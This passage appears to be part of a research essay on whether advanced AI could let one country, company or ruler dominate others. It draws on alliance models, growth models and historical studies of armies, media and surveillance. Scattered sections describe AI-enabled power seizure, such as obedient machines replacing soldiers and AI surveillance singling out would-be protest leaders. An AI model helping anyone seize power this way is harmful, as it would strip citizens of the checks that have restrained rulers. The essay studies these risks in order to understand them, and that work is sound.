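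According to Bloch's survey, *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (2010), allies hold back both because each gets only part of the prize and because each can leave the effort to the others. Konishi and Pan found in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (2021) that no meaningful alliance forms if the allies' efforts can substitute for one another too easily, or if each ally's effort depends too heavily on the others'.

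Whom the allies include also depends on what they are fighting for. In the earlier example with ten followers and *m* at 2, suppose the winners divide a prize equally. Each member of an alliance of all ten can expect 6.9% of the prize. In an alliance of seven, with the other three contending separately, each member can expect 7.3%. The seven would prefer to keep the others out, even though this raises the leader's chance of winning from 31% to 46%. If they only want to avoid being ruled, they have no such reason to exclude anyone, because one follower's freedom doesn't reduce another's.

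The leader can also recruit allies. Bloch describes a model by the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook in which any group with more than half of all resources can seize the rest. Our leader has 40 of the 100 units, so needs only two of the ten followers to reach 52. The followers need nine of their ten for a majority, because eight have only 48 units.

The two defectors would be making a serious mistake, because the leader could then take their resources too. Niou and Ordeshook assume that governments foresee this and refuse any gain that would endanger their survival. The balance holds in their model partly because of this foresight. A frightened government, or one that thinks the leader will win anyway, might take the deal.

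### Free-riding and waiting for others to move

Even followers who all want the same thing may fail to act. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people have a reason to *free-ride*, or leave others to provide something that benefits everyone. He and Richard Zeckhauser later applied the idea to military alliances, where small members tend to rely on large ones.

Suppose *m* is 2 and followers who stay out of the resistance contribute nothing to it. Suppose also that each of our ten followers would lose 100 if dominated and 7 by joining the resistance, where the 7 might represent lost trade or the risk of retaliation. Each percentage point off the leader's chance of winning is therefore worth 1 to every follower, including those who did not help.

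| Followers already resisting | Leader's chance of winning | Drop if one more joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.2 points |
| 1 | 98% | 6.1 points |
| 2 | 92% | 8.6 points |
| 6 | 55% | 7.7 points |
| 7 | 48% | 6.6 points |
| 9 | 35% | 4.7 points |

If nobody is resisting, the first follower to resist would give up 7 to gain 2.2, so it waits, and so does everyone else. If two are resisting, a third gains by joining, and so do others until seven are resisting. The eighth free-rides because its help would be worth 66 to the ten followers together but only 6.6 to itself. The same followers with the same wishes could therefore end up with no resistance, or with seven resisting and three free-riding.

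It would help if each follower promised to resist only if at least six others do, so that no one would have to go first. But they would have to trust one another's promises and make them quickly. If the leader's relative strength grows for a month at the rate in the earlier example, no follower gains more than 5.8 by joining, however many others already have. If joining also brings a loss of 7, even an alliance of seven would then break up.

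The problem is usually worse among citizens, because one person among millions makes almost no difference to the outcome. People do still revolt, and *threshold models* suggest how. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person joins a crowd once a certain number of others have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would act alone, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

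The economist Timur Kuran added that people living under a repressive government often hide what they think, so nobody, including the people who would take part, can see how close the population is to revolt. This is why a regime can look secure until shortly before it falls. It also means that, instead of winning over the whole population, a controller might only need to find and frighten the few people willing to go first, which AI surveillance could be very good at.

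### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A leader might also become dominant without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could do so through economic growth alone. It sets aside the possibility that others would intervene by force and calls its conclusions speculative.

If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size stays the same. But AGI might let countries turn output into computers and robots that work to produce more output. Forethought models this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*(*t*) is output at time *t*, *Y*₀ is output at the start, and *k* is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so larger economies grow faster.

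For example, suppose one economy starts at size 2 and another at size 1, with *k* equal to 0.01 per year. They initially grow at 2% and 1% a year. The larger economy is 6 times the size of the smaller after 40 years and 51 times after 49 years. In year 50 the equation makes the larger economy infinite, so it can only describe a period before physical limits take over. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

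The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

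Forethought is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. Followers who can buy access to a model can train their own on its answers, and they can take apart any robots they buy. Much of the world's physical production would also stay abroad. If American AI taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, Germany would end up with the robots. A leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, at some cost to its own companies. A small group that had already seized power at home might be willing to do that, as might a group of allies trying to hold back authoritarian rivals.

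Leaks might also decrease on their own. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that spying would become much harder once AI replaced human researchers, because no human would know the secrets. In the leak formula above, *c* would then fall while *g* rose.

A winning bloc would also have trouble acting together, because some of its members could turn on the rest. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy combined and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the winners could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that no group starts. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent its regions from breaking away.

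Forethought considers a single company less likely to succeed, though still plausible. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI would need to control more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital before its rivals caught up. Forethought estimates that everyone else's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, the company could pass that in nine months if its capital doubled every month. But Forethought estimates that just after AGI, capital would double closer to once a year, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years.

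## Historical studies of weapons and political equality

Weapons are the precedent people cite most often when they ask whether giving ordinary people a powerful technology has ever made them harder to oppress. George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. Orwell thought this rule was generally true but had exceptions. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones.

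His main example was the musket, which almost any country could produce and which he credited with the success of the American and French revolutions. Rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. He thought every later advance in weapons had favoured the state over the individual. He expected the bomb to leave two or three superstates that could not conquer one another and would use it only to threaten people unable to retaliate.

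Orwell wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle, it might have ended the centralised police state, but it might also have brought back barbarism. AI is hard to classify by his test. Copying a trained model's weights is easier than making a bicycle, but training a frontier model and running a million copies of it each take a budget on the scale of a battleship's.

The rule also combines two ways a weapon could help ordinary people. They might own it and use it against their ruler, or the ruler might need huge numbers of them to carry it, which would let them bargain, refuse orders or change sides. The musket did some of both, so the difference is easy to miss. But sharing AI among citizens would reproduce only the ownership, while obedient machines could remove the ruler's need for soldiers.

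### Rulers who need many soldiers

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski built a theory around rulers' need for soldiers. Central to it was the *military participation ratio*, which Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, defines as the size of the military relative to society. A country of 50 million people with 500,000 in uniform has a ratio of 1%. Andreski argued that a high ratio tends to make a society more equal, because rulers have to keep so many people willing to fight. If a few armoured horsemen can win every battle, they tend to become an aristocracy. In Andreski's view, military organisation shapes society mainly by distributing "the ability to use violence" (quoted in Liberty and Power, *Stanislav Andreski*, 2005).

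This ratio does not measure who owns the weapons. A conscript's rifle belongs to the state and usually goes back to the armoury.

A large army doesn't guarantee concessions, though. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) compared full-time soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants and found unusually large forces in Marxist states, most of which were dictatorships. It argued that the type of regime determines the size of the army, the reverse of Andreski's causal order. In China's warlord period (1916–1928), commanders needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers but conceded little to them, because they could always recruit more poor men. Soldiers' bargaining power therefore depends on how hard they are to replace as well as how many the ruler needs.

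The concessions may also fall well short of political power. Andreski's cases include ancient China's Warring States, where rulers who needed peasants as infantry rewarded them with land and rank but remained absolute monarchs. Yagil Levy uses the term *convertibility* for a group's ability to turn military service into civilian rewards such as rights, and argues that it varies with how militarised a society is.

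### Railways and the mass army

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied what determined how many soldiers rulers used. They collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and focused on years of war, which gave them 443 observations.

| Century | Average army in war years | Average share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
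| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

The share hardly changed during Orwell's age of the musket. Onorato and colleagues think food was the main obstacle to larger armies. Without railways to supply it, an army of millions would have starved, and even Napoleon's much smaller armies had to keep moving partly because they ate everything nearby.

They first tested this by comparing each country's army before and after certain dates. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, armies were on average 2 million larger and took in an extra 2.1 percentage points of the population. After 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical, both figures fell sharply. The French Revolution of 1789, which historians often credit with inventing the mass army, made no clear difference across the thirteen powers. They then added the length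 of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles to the analysis. Armies tended to be larger when countries had longer railways and smaller when they had cruise missiles, and once these factors were included, the dates explained little more.

Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting war tended to take over railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. This makes it less likely that governments built railways because they already wanted large armies. Between 1813 and 1917, Britain's navy grew by a little over 150% and its army by 1,231%, which fits the railway explanation because trains help an army far more than a fleet.

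The evidence on missiles is weaker. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the link between missiles and smaller armies disappears if one leaves out both world wars. Historians also disagree about whether warfare changed after 1789. Eloranta and Hoffman's review of the field, *Cliometric Approaches to War*, concludes that the Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars did change the nature of warfare. France's army had about 732,000 soldiers in 1794, twice its previous peak, but that was only 2.7% of the population, and the share was back to 1.7% a year later.

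The railway result counts against Orwell's rule. A rail network requires the heavy industry that he thought favoured despots, yet it made rulers need more people than ever before. Onorato and colleagues didn't measure political equality, so their study doesn't show whether those people gained anything from being needed.

### Votes and taxes in return for service

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, suggest why conscripts might have gained the vote. Suppose an oligarchy conscripts its citizens. It can't watch every soldier, and it will lose the war if most of them make no effort. It could promise them a share of the country's income, but they have reason to doubt this promise, because the oligarchs can break it once peace returns. The vote is harder to take back, and it lets soldiers redistribute income themselves.

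In this model, the oligarchs keep a wartime promise of democracy because another war may come soon, and citizens who had been cheated would not fight in it. The oligarchs are most likely to extend the vote when the foreign threat is moderate. They concede nothing if they would lose little in a defeat. If they would lose nearly everything, they will need soldiers so badly in future that citizens can believe a promise of money, so they can offer that instead of the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Germany built a welfare state before it became a democracy. They apply the theory only to mass armies, not to professional volunteers.

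Much of their evidence is about timing. They list Austria, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden as adopting universal suffrage in 1918 or 1919, Denmark and Norway in 1915, and France and Italy in 1946. But the Netherlands and the three Scandinavian countries were neutral in the First World War. The theory might still apply to them because they kept armies ready, but none had millions of veterans to reward. After the Russian Revolution of 1917, governments also worried about revolution at home, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have explained extensions of the vote as a way of avoiding it. These explanations are very hard to separate because the reforms all came during or soon after a world war.

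Research on taxes allows a better comparison, between rate changes in countries that mobilised for war and in countries that didn't. In advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War, the top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920, while in the others it rose from 10% to 17%, according to figures from Scheve and Stasavage's book cited in *Taxation as Compensation* (New Rambler Review). The difference was smaller in the Second World War, partly because countries that had not mobilised also raised their rates sharply.

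*Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) made a similar comparison for inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000. It found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised these taxes and little evidence that extending the vote did. The political science site Good Authority notes that the data cover 19 countries and that only wars of mass mobilisation had this effect, so the cost of war can't be the whole explanation. *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), by the same researchers, argued that mobilisation led people to demand that the rich carry a fairer share of the burden.

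Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass war raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the economic resources to prevent the increase. Causation can also run from politics to armies. Onorato and colleagues found some evidence that more democratic great powers mobilised a larger share of their people, perhaps because citizens with rights are more willing to fight.

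Each of these results is weak evidence on its own, because much of the data comes from the two world wars. They also all concern people whom the state needed and armed for its own purposes, so they are not evidence that citizens gain power by owning weapons privately.

### Soldiers who refuse

Bargaining over votes and taxes takes years, but soldiers who refuse an order can decide a crisis in a day. Rouanet and Piano (2023), in *Drafting the Great Army*, describe widespread draft evasion as the major obstacle to Napoleon's conscription system. Draft evasion didn't bring Napoleon down, but soldiers have brought down other rulers by changing sides. In the Philippines in February 1986, the defence minister and a senior general broke with President Ferdinand Marcos, and huge crowds surrounded the camps where the two had taken refuge. Marines with tanks turned back instead of driving through the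 crowds, and Marcos fled the country within days.

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied such conflicts in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede, and classified each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. The nonviolent campaigns were also much larger, averaging about 200,000 participants compared with about 50,000. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that far more people are able and willing to join an unarmed protest, and that a large and varied crowd is more likely to include soldiers' friends and relatives. Soldiers are also more reluctant to shoot people who aren't shooting at them.

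If this is right, weapons in the hands of protesters can backfire by making soldiers close ranks. However, people may take up arms mostly against regimes so brutal that peaceful protest looks hopeless, and campaigns against those regimes would fail more often whatever the method. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to control for this by comparing similar regimes, but they couldn't measure everything the participants knew. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley have also pointed out that many campaigns classified as nonviolent in such datasets included riots. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has since fallen. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8% of violent ones.

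Refusal also fails if the ruler can find someone else who will obey. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

Some rulers have avoided relying on their own people by hiring foreigners. Onorato and colleagues cite estimates that about half of the Dutch army was foreign in the 17th century, as were more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles of the Thirty Years' War. Both countries hired foreigners mainly because their own populations were small, but the practice meant that a ruler with enough money could have a large army while owing his own subjects very little. This may be the closest precedent for an army of machines. Unlike obedient machines, though, mercenaries could turn on their employer. Spain's unpaid troops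 mutinied and sacked Antwerp in 1576.

### Where citizens have the guns

The comparison between shared AI and private firearms depends on what armed citizens have achieved by themselves. They have sometimes protected people whom the state would not protect. In Louisiana in 1964, Black residents formed the Deacons for Defense and Justice, an armed group that guarded civil rights workers against the Ku Klux Klan. Guerrillas with rifles have also worn down foreign armies until they withdrew, as in Afghanistan in the 1980s, though the Afghans also had missiles from abroad. But a dictator has reason to keep fighting long after a foreign occupier would have left, because he may lose his life if he loses power.

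After the Soviet army withdrew from Afghanistan and the government it had supported fell in 1992, the armed factions fought one another for control, and local commanders ruled much of the country as warlords. Something similar happened in Somalia after its dictator fled in 1991.

Armed citizens can also destroy a democracy. In 1898, armed white supremacists in Wilmington, North Carolina, overthrew the city's elected government, which included Black officials, and killed many Black residents. Privately owned guns were common in Wilmington, but one faction had more of them, was better organised and faced no intervention from the state or federal government. Widely distributed AI could likewise give a violent faction the means to dominate its neighbours, even if it also makes a national dictatorship harder.

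Rates of civilian gun ownership don't show a simple pattern either. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that in 2017 there were about 120 civilian firearms per 100 people in the United States, 53 in Yemen, 32 in Finland and fewer than 1 in Japan. Yemen was in a civil war and the Houthi movement ruled its capital, while Finland and Japan were stable democracies. Four countries are too few to show that guns have no effect, but they make it hard to believe that private gun ownership is what keeps governments in check.

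Collapse also spreads guns, so the civil wars don't prove that guns cause collapse either. In Albania in 1997, fraudulent investment schemes wiped out many families' savings, and protests turned into an armed revolt. Soldiers deserted, and crowds looted more than half a million weapons from the depots. The president agreed to early elections, lost his majority and resigned, so in one sense the uprising worked. About 2,000 people died, many of them killed by criminals and feuding neighbours. The army's refusal to defend the government may have mattered more than the looted guns, since the desertions left the depots open.

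### When machines can do the fighting

The historical case for popular power is therefore much stronger where rulers needed people than where people only had weapons. Obedient machines would weaken the stronger check by making rulers less dependent on people. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, an oligarchy gives up power because it can't otherwise make soldiers fight hard, but it wouldn't have to offer machines a vote or a pension to get full effort from them. Chenoweth and Stephan find that protesters win partly by getting soldiers to change sides. Soldiers may have relatives in the crowd, but obedient machines would have no such ties to make them switch.

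Partial automation could make a small loyal minority sufficient while most of the army is still human. Suppose an army has 100 units and each has a 10% chance of obeying an order to attack protesters. If the ruler needs 20 units, he has only about a 0.2% chance of finding enough. If machines do most of the work and he needs only 2, he will almost certainly find them. This calculation assumes that each unit decides independently, but real units watch one another and would tend to obey or refuse together.

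Cruise missiles may have started this process, if Onorato and colleagues are right about them. But modern armies still employ large numbers of people. As long as people also maintain the machines and run the power stations and factories they depend on, workers could refuse to service a dictator's drones or strike at the plant that makes them. That would preserve some of the old bargaining power, but only for a smaller group that the ruler could pay well or watch closely, and it would shrink further as AI took over the maintenance.

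In 1954, Andreski worried about the growing advantage of organised armed forces over unarmed people. *Liberty and Power* quotes him as saying that better transport and communication would make it "fairly easy" to keep the world's people down. He doubted that even the United States would keep its liberal traditions if it dominated everyone else.

If AI replaced soldiers, citizens with their own AI would have to supply the check on power that soldiers used to provide by refusing orders. Rifles are a poor guide to whether they could, because a rifle doesn't help its owner find out what a general is planning or persuade a million strangers to act on the same day, and AI might do both. AI might also help a faction like Wilmington's organise faster, and it could design better weapons. Joint action would matter at least as much as it did for the protesters in Manila, but protesters could no longer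 count on soldiers refusing to attack them.

Armies could preserve part of the old check by building machines that refuse unlawful orders, though such machines would be only partly obedient. They could also require a human soldier to approve each use of lethal force. Neither safeguard would work if the head of state could remove it, and he might try to do so long before he gave any order that a soldier would have refused.

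## Historical studies of print, broadcasting and the internet

Printing, broadcasting and the internet may be better precedents for AI than rifles. If spreading those technologies also spread political power, that would support the citizens' version of the claim. Economists have tried to measure this, but rich or rebellious places often get new technology first, so a protest in a city full of smartphones may have little to do with the phones. Researchers therefore look for cases where a technology reached some places early for reasons unrelated to politics.

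### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg developed his press in Mainz around 1450, and printing spread outwards from there. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) uses a city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had a press by 1500. It finds that cities with at least one press by then were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The method works only if distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing, which is doubtful because many cities near Mainz were in the Holy Roman Empire, where the emperor struggled to stop local rulers from changing the official religion. A 2011 version of the paper found weaker effects across Western Europe as a whole, but also signs that early presses still influenced people's religion in the 19th century.

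The number of independent printers in a city may have mattered, as well as whether it had a press at all. The economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold compared German-speaking cities with more and less competition among printers, using printers' deaths as a source of chance variation in competition. Cities with more competition produced more Protestant writing and were more likely to pass laws establishing the Reformation. A plausible reason is that a city council could pressure a single printer more easily than several rivals. This is some of the best historical support for having several AI providers instead of one.

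However, ordinary people did not necessarily have more power in Protestant cities. In 1525, rebellious peasants in southern Germany printed thousands of copies of their demands, the Twelve Articles. The princes' armies crushed the revolt and killed perhaps 100,000 people. Many princes who became Protestant then took over the Church's land and courts. Printing helped weaken the pope, but much of the power he lost went to local rulers.

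### Radio before and after Hitler took power

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas of Germany with and without access to radio. When the democratic Weimar government introduced pro-government political news, Nazi popularity grew more slowly in the areas with radio. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and the Nazis used radio to campaign for the last competitive election that March. According to an earlier version of the paper, one month of Nazi control cancelled radio's entire negative effect on the party's vote.

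The German state tightened its control of broadcasting in 1932, which made it easier for the Nazis to take over radio when they came to power. Listeners had the same radio sets as before, but the Nazis now decided what they heard. The Nazis also promoted a cheap "people's receiver" because they wanted more Germans to listen. Someone who seized a provider of hosted AI could change the advice all its users get just as quickly.

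Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio broadcasts helped the party enrol members and later incited people to attack Jews or denounce them to the authorities. The antisemitic broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism was historically high, and they backfired where it was historically low. Someone who took control of everyone's AI adviser might likewise find it easier to inflame existing hatreds than to create new ones. But an AI adviser, unlike a broadcast, could tailor its arguments to each listener.

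### Phones and social media in protests

In December 2011, protests spread across Russia after a parliamentary election that many people thought was fraudulent. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, asked whether VK, the country's dominant social network, had helped them spread. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, had studied in St Petersburg, and many of the first users were fellow students who brought in friends from home. Cities that happened to send more students to his university while he was there therefore tended to get VK sooner. The economists accounted for how many students each city had sent several years earlier and later, so that they weren't just measuring which cities produced a lot of students.

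Enikolopov and colleagues found that a 10% increase in VK penetration raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. The journal has since published an online corrigendum to the article, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

VK seems to have helped people coordinate, for example on where and when to meet, more than it spread criticism of the government. In fact, it increased support for the government. It could increase both protests and support because a protest needs only a small part of a city's population. Enikolopov and colleagues also found a threshold in VK's effect on protests, which fits the idea that people join only when enough others do.

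Protests were less common in cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook. People find it easier to organise on a network that everybody uses, but a government also finds it easier to control one network than several. Durov said he refused the security service's requests to shut down opposition groups on VK. He left the company in 2014, and businessmen close to the Kremlin ended up in control of it. Russians who had organised on VK still had their accounts, but could no longer count on the owner to protect them.

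Mobile phones had a more conditional effect in Africa. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) combined maps of phone coverage across the continent between 1998 and 2012 with data on where protests happened and who took part. Phones increased protest during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by taking a day off to march, but had no detectable effect on mass protest in good years. People with phones reacted more strongly to the state of the economy, which suggests that they were better informed, and to their neighbours' protests, which suggests that phones helped them coordinate.

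### Giving students uncensored internet access

These studies measure whether people protested, but they don't show what individuals do when given a tool their government doesn't want them to have. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this directly in Beijing. China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, including Google and the *New York Times*. In 2015 only a few per cent of the country's internet users got around it, though the software to do so cost at most $25 a month.

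Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited 1,807 students at two universities, most of them at one of the most prestigious in China. They set aside 331 who already used software for bypassing censorship and randomly gave about two-thirds of the rest a premium version, free for 18 months. The software took less than a minute to set up. Chen and Yang could see which foreign sites these students visited, but not what they read on encrypted sites such as Facebook.

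Chen and Yang also randomly chose some students for four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, the students received newsletters describing blocked news sites and explaining that these often covered sensitive events differently. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition. Some students without the software received the encouragement too, but on its own it changed almost nothing.

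Access alone also did very little. Only 55% of the students who got the software without encouragement activated it, whereas 86% of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated that within a week. About a quarter of those who activated the software then hardly used it, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly visited foreign news sites. Multiplied together, these figures give fewer than 2 regular readers of blocked news for every 100 students with free access.

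Encouragement raised activation to 69%. The newsletters had little effect on reading, but the quizzes increased it, and students kept reading more after the payments stopped. Across all the students with access, encouragement added 3.4 minutes a week on the *New York Times*, about a quarter of the 13 minutes or so that paying subscribers in the United States spent on the site. Students who had received encouragement also read much more when a big censored story broke. Their reading rose by 157% in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about the hidden wealth of politicians and other rich people.

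Fear doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since a few dollars were enough to change the students' behavior. Most of those who used the software also visited pornographic sites at least once, even though they knew it logged their browsing. Chen and Yang think an important obstacle was that students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

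Reading the news changed what the students believed. By the end of the experiment, those with both access and encouragement answered 0.9 more questions correctly than other students on a seven-question quiz about censored events. They expected Chinese economic growth to be 0.9 percentage points lower, and their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to apply to graduate schools abroad, but no more likely to report protesting or voting in local elections.

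If one student knew about a censored event, a roommate without access had about a 12% chance of learning of it from them. Chen and Yang used this figure to simulate what would happen if every student received the software. The share who knew about the Panama Papers would rise by only 3 percentage points. Adding encouragement would raise it by another 30 points, to 98%. They assumed that the government would not respond, but they think giving everyone access would probably trigger a crackdown.

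The lack of protest is weaker evidence than it seems. A student who has privately lost trust in the government would be reckless to protest alone, and the experiment reached too few people to show what an entire informed population would do. The participants also attended elite universities and had good prospects under the existing system, and about a quarter of them dropped out before the final survey. The evidence on access is stronger because it comes mostly from records of people's online activity rather than self-reports.

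For the citizens' version of the argument, the result means that far fewer people might use AI against a would-be ruler than have access to it. Most might use it for homework, work and entertainment. AI could narrow this gap, since an assistant can mention an important story to someone who never thought to look for it. But the assistant would then be providing the encouragement, so its maker would have a great deal of influence over what people looked for.

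Access was also least reliable during sensitive periods, when it mattered most. Chen and Yang note that the authorities temporarily cut off some of the cheaper services at such times, including during the annual meeting of the legislature. For most of the year, the authorities could tolerate gaps in the Firewall because so few people used them.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied how local authorities in China bought facial-recognition AI and whether it reduced unrest. It combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about 3 million government contracts. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police and other security agencies there bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Areas that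 bought the technology also hired fewer police officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because troubled areas buy more AI and would probably have more unrest anyway. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the fact that certain weather conditions make unrest more likely when tension is already high elsewhere in the country. They tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of AI.

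| One standard deviation more of | Change in the effect of weather that favours unrest |
|---|---|
| Facial-recognition AI bought by security agencies | About a quarter smaller |
| The same AI combined with high-resolution cameras | More than half smaller |
| Cameras alone | No clear change |
| AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No clear change |

The last row makes it less likely that security AI was just a sign of a modern, competent local government. However, the result in the first row is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis, and local officials still chose how much AI to buy. News reports may also miss some unrest, though Beraja and colleagues argue that China does not generally censor news of local unrest, and they found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of events. They do not claim that AI is the main reason the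 regime is stable.

They also found that buying AI for political control helped the industry that supplied it. Within two years of winning their first contract from a security agency in an area with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49% more software, some of it for commercial customers. A government that buys AI to keep control at home may therefore also improve the AI it can later use for that purpose.

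Citizens can use facial recognition too, but equally good software would still leave them far behind the state, which has the data and can send someone to make an arrest. In Belarus in 2020, a developer showed how the technology could identify masked riot police. But no protest movement has a network of street cameras or a national file of identity photographs, while one police contract in the Chinese data called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

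### Whether rulers catch up

In a common account of these technologies, challengers benefit first and rulers adapt later. Small groups can try something new without permission, while officials may not notice the danger or may lack laws that cover it. Once officials notice, they can license the printers, buy the company, watch the users or publish their own propaganda. They usually have more money than their opponents, and they can threaten anyone who owns a press or a server.

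Russia fits this account fairly well. VK helped protesters in 2011, and the Kremlin's allies controlled it a few years later. Chenoweth reported that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2010, as one would expect if governments had learned to handle movements that organise online. But movements may also be failing for other reasons, such as relying too much on street marches.

Other cases fit the pattern badly. In Germany, radio first helped an elected government and hurt the Nazis, who were then the challengers. In China, the state led in facial recognition from the beginning. Protestantism in northern Germany has survived for five centuries, so rulers did not simply undo what printing had helped to start. The studies also measure different things, from votes to religion to protests, and none follows one technology from a challenger's early success to a ruler's response.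 The pattern comes from comparing separate cases, which makes it easy to choose the ones that fit.

Adaptation can also fail. Egypt's government cut off the internet in January 2011, but the protests continued and President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later. In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked dozens of social media platforms. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested, security forces killed many of them, and the prime minister resigned within a week of the ban. Some of the protesters then used Discord, a chat service, to debate who should lead an interim government.

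The time rulers need to take control of a medium seems to depend partly on who owns the equipment. Hundreds of printers in dozens of independent cities owned the early presses, so no emperor could take them all over. German radio already belonged largely to the state in 1933, and the Nazis took control of it in a month. AI that runs in a few companies' data centres would be more like German radio, while open-weight models on privately owned machines would be more like the early presses, at least for people who could afford to run them.

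## Historical studies of states facing a front-runner

The history of states is the best record of what rivals do when one of them pulls ahead. States often start closer to equal, whereas citizens who oppose a ruler usually start far behind, and no government above states can stop one from conquering the rest. This history gives less support than one might expect to two assumptions about AI power. People who expect a balance among states tend to assume that the others would combine against any leader, while people who fear a single dominant state tend to assume that it could make even a temporary lead permanent.

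### Whether states combine against the strongest

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known version of *balance-of-power theory* in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no higher authority to protect them, so each has to protect itself. If one becomes strong enough to threaten the others, they can build up their own forces or form an alliance. Waltz expected states to join the weaker side because the stronger side endangers them. These choices can produce a balance even if no state wants one. Europe's history fits the theory quite well. Coalitions eventually stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler from ruling the continent, although Napoleon defeated several coalitions before losing.

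In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) checked whether the same thing happened elsewhere. Their eight case studies, two of them about Rome, cover more than 2,000 years and also appear in a companion book, *The balance of power in world history*, edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth.

| State system | Front-runner | What happened |
|---|---|---|
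| Near East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria | An alliance checked its advance in 853 BCE, but it later ruled most of the region. |
| Greece, 5th century BCE | Persia | About 30 of several hundred Greek cities fought the invasion of 480 BCE, and won. |
| Mediterranean, about 200 BCE | Rome | Greek states asked Rome for help against nearer threats, and Rome ended up ruling them. |
| India, 500–232 BCE | Magadha | It grew into the Maurya empire, which ruled most of the subcontinent. |
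| China, 656–221 BCE | Qin | It conquered all its rivals. |
| The Americas, from about 1400 | Aztecs and Incas | Each dominated its region until the Spanish arrived. |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | Its neighbours mostly accepted its leading position. |

Only the Greeks clearly stopped the front-runner, though most Greek cities stayed neutral or sided with Persia. Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that state systems have no general tendency towards balance. A post for Oxford University Press (2019) draws the same lesson from China, where the system of rival states never came back.

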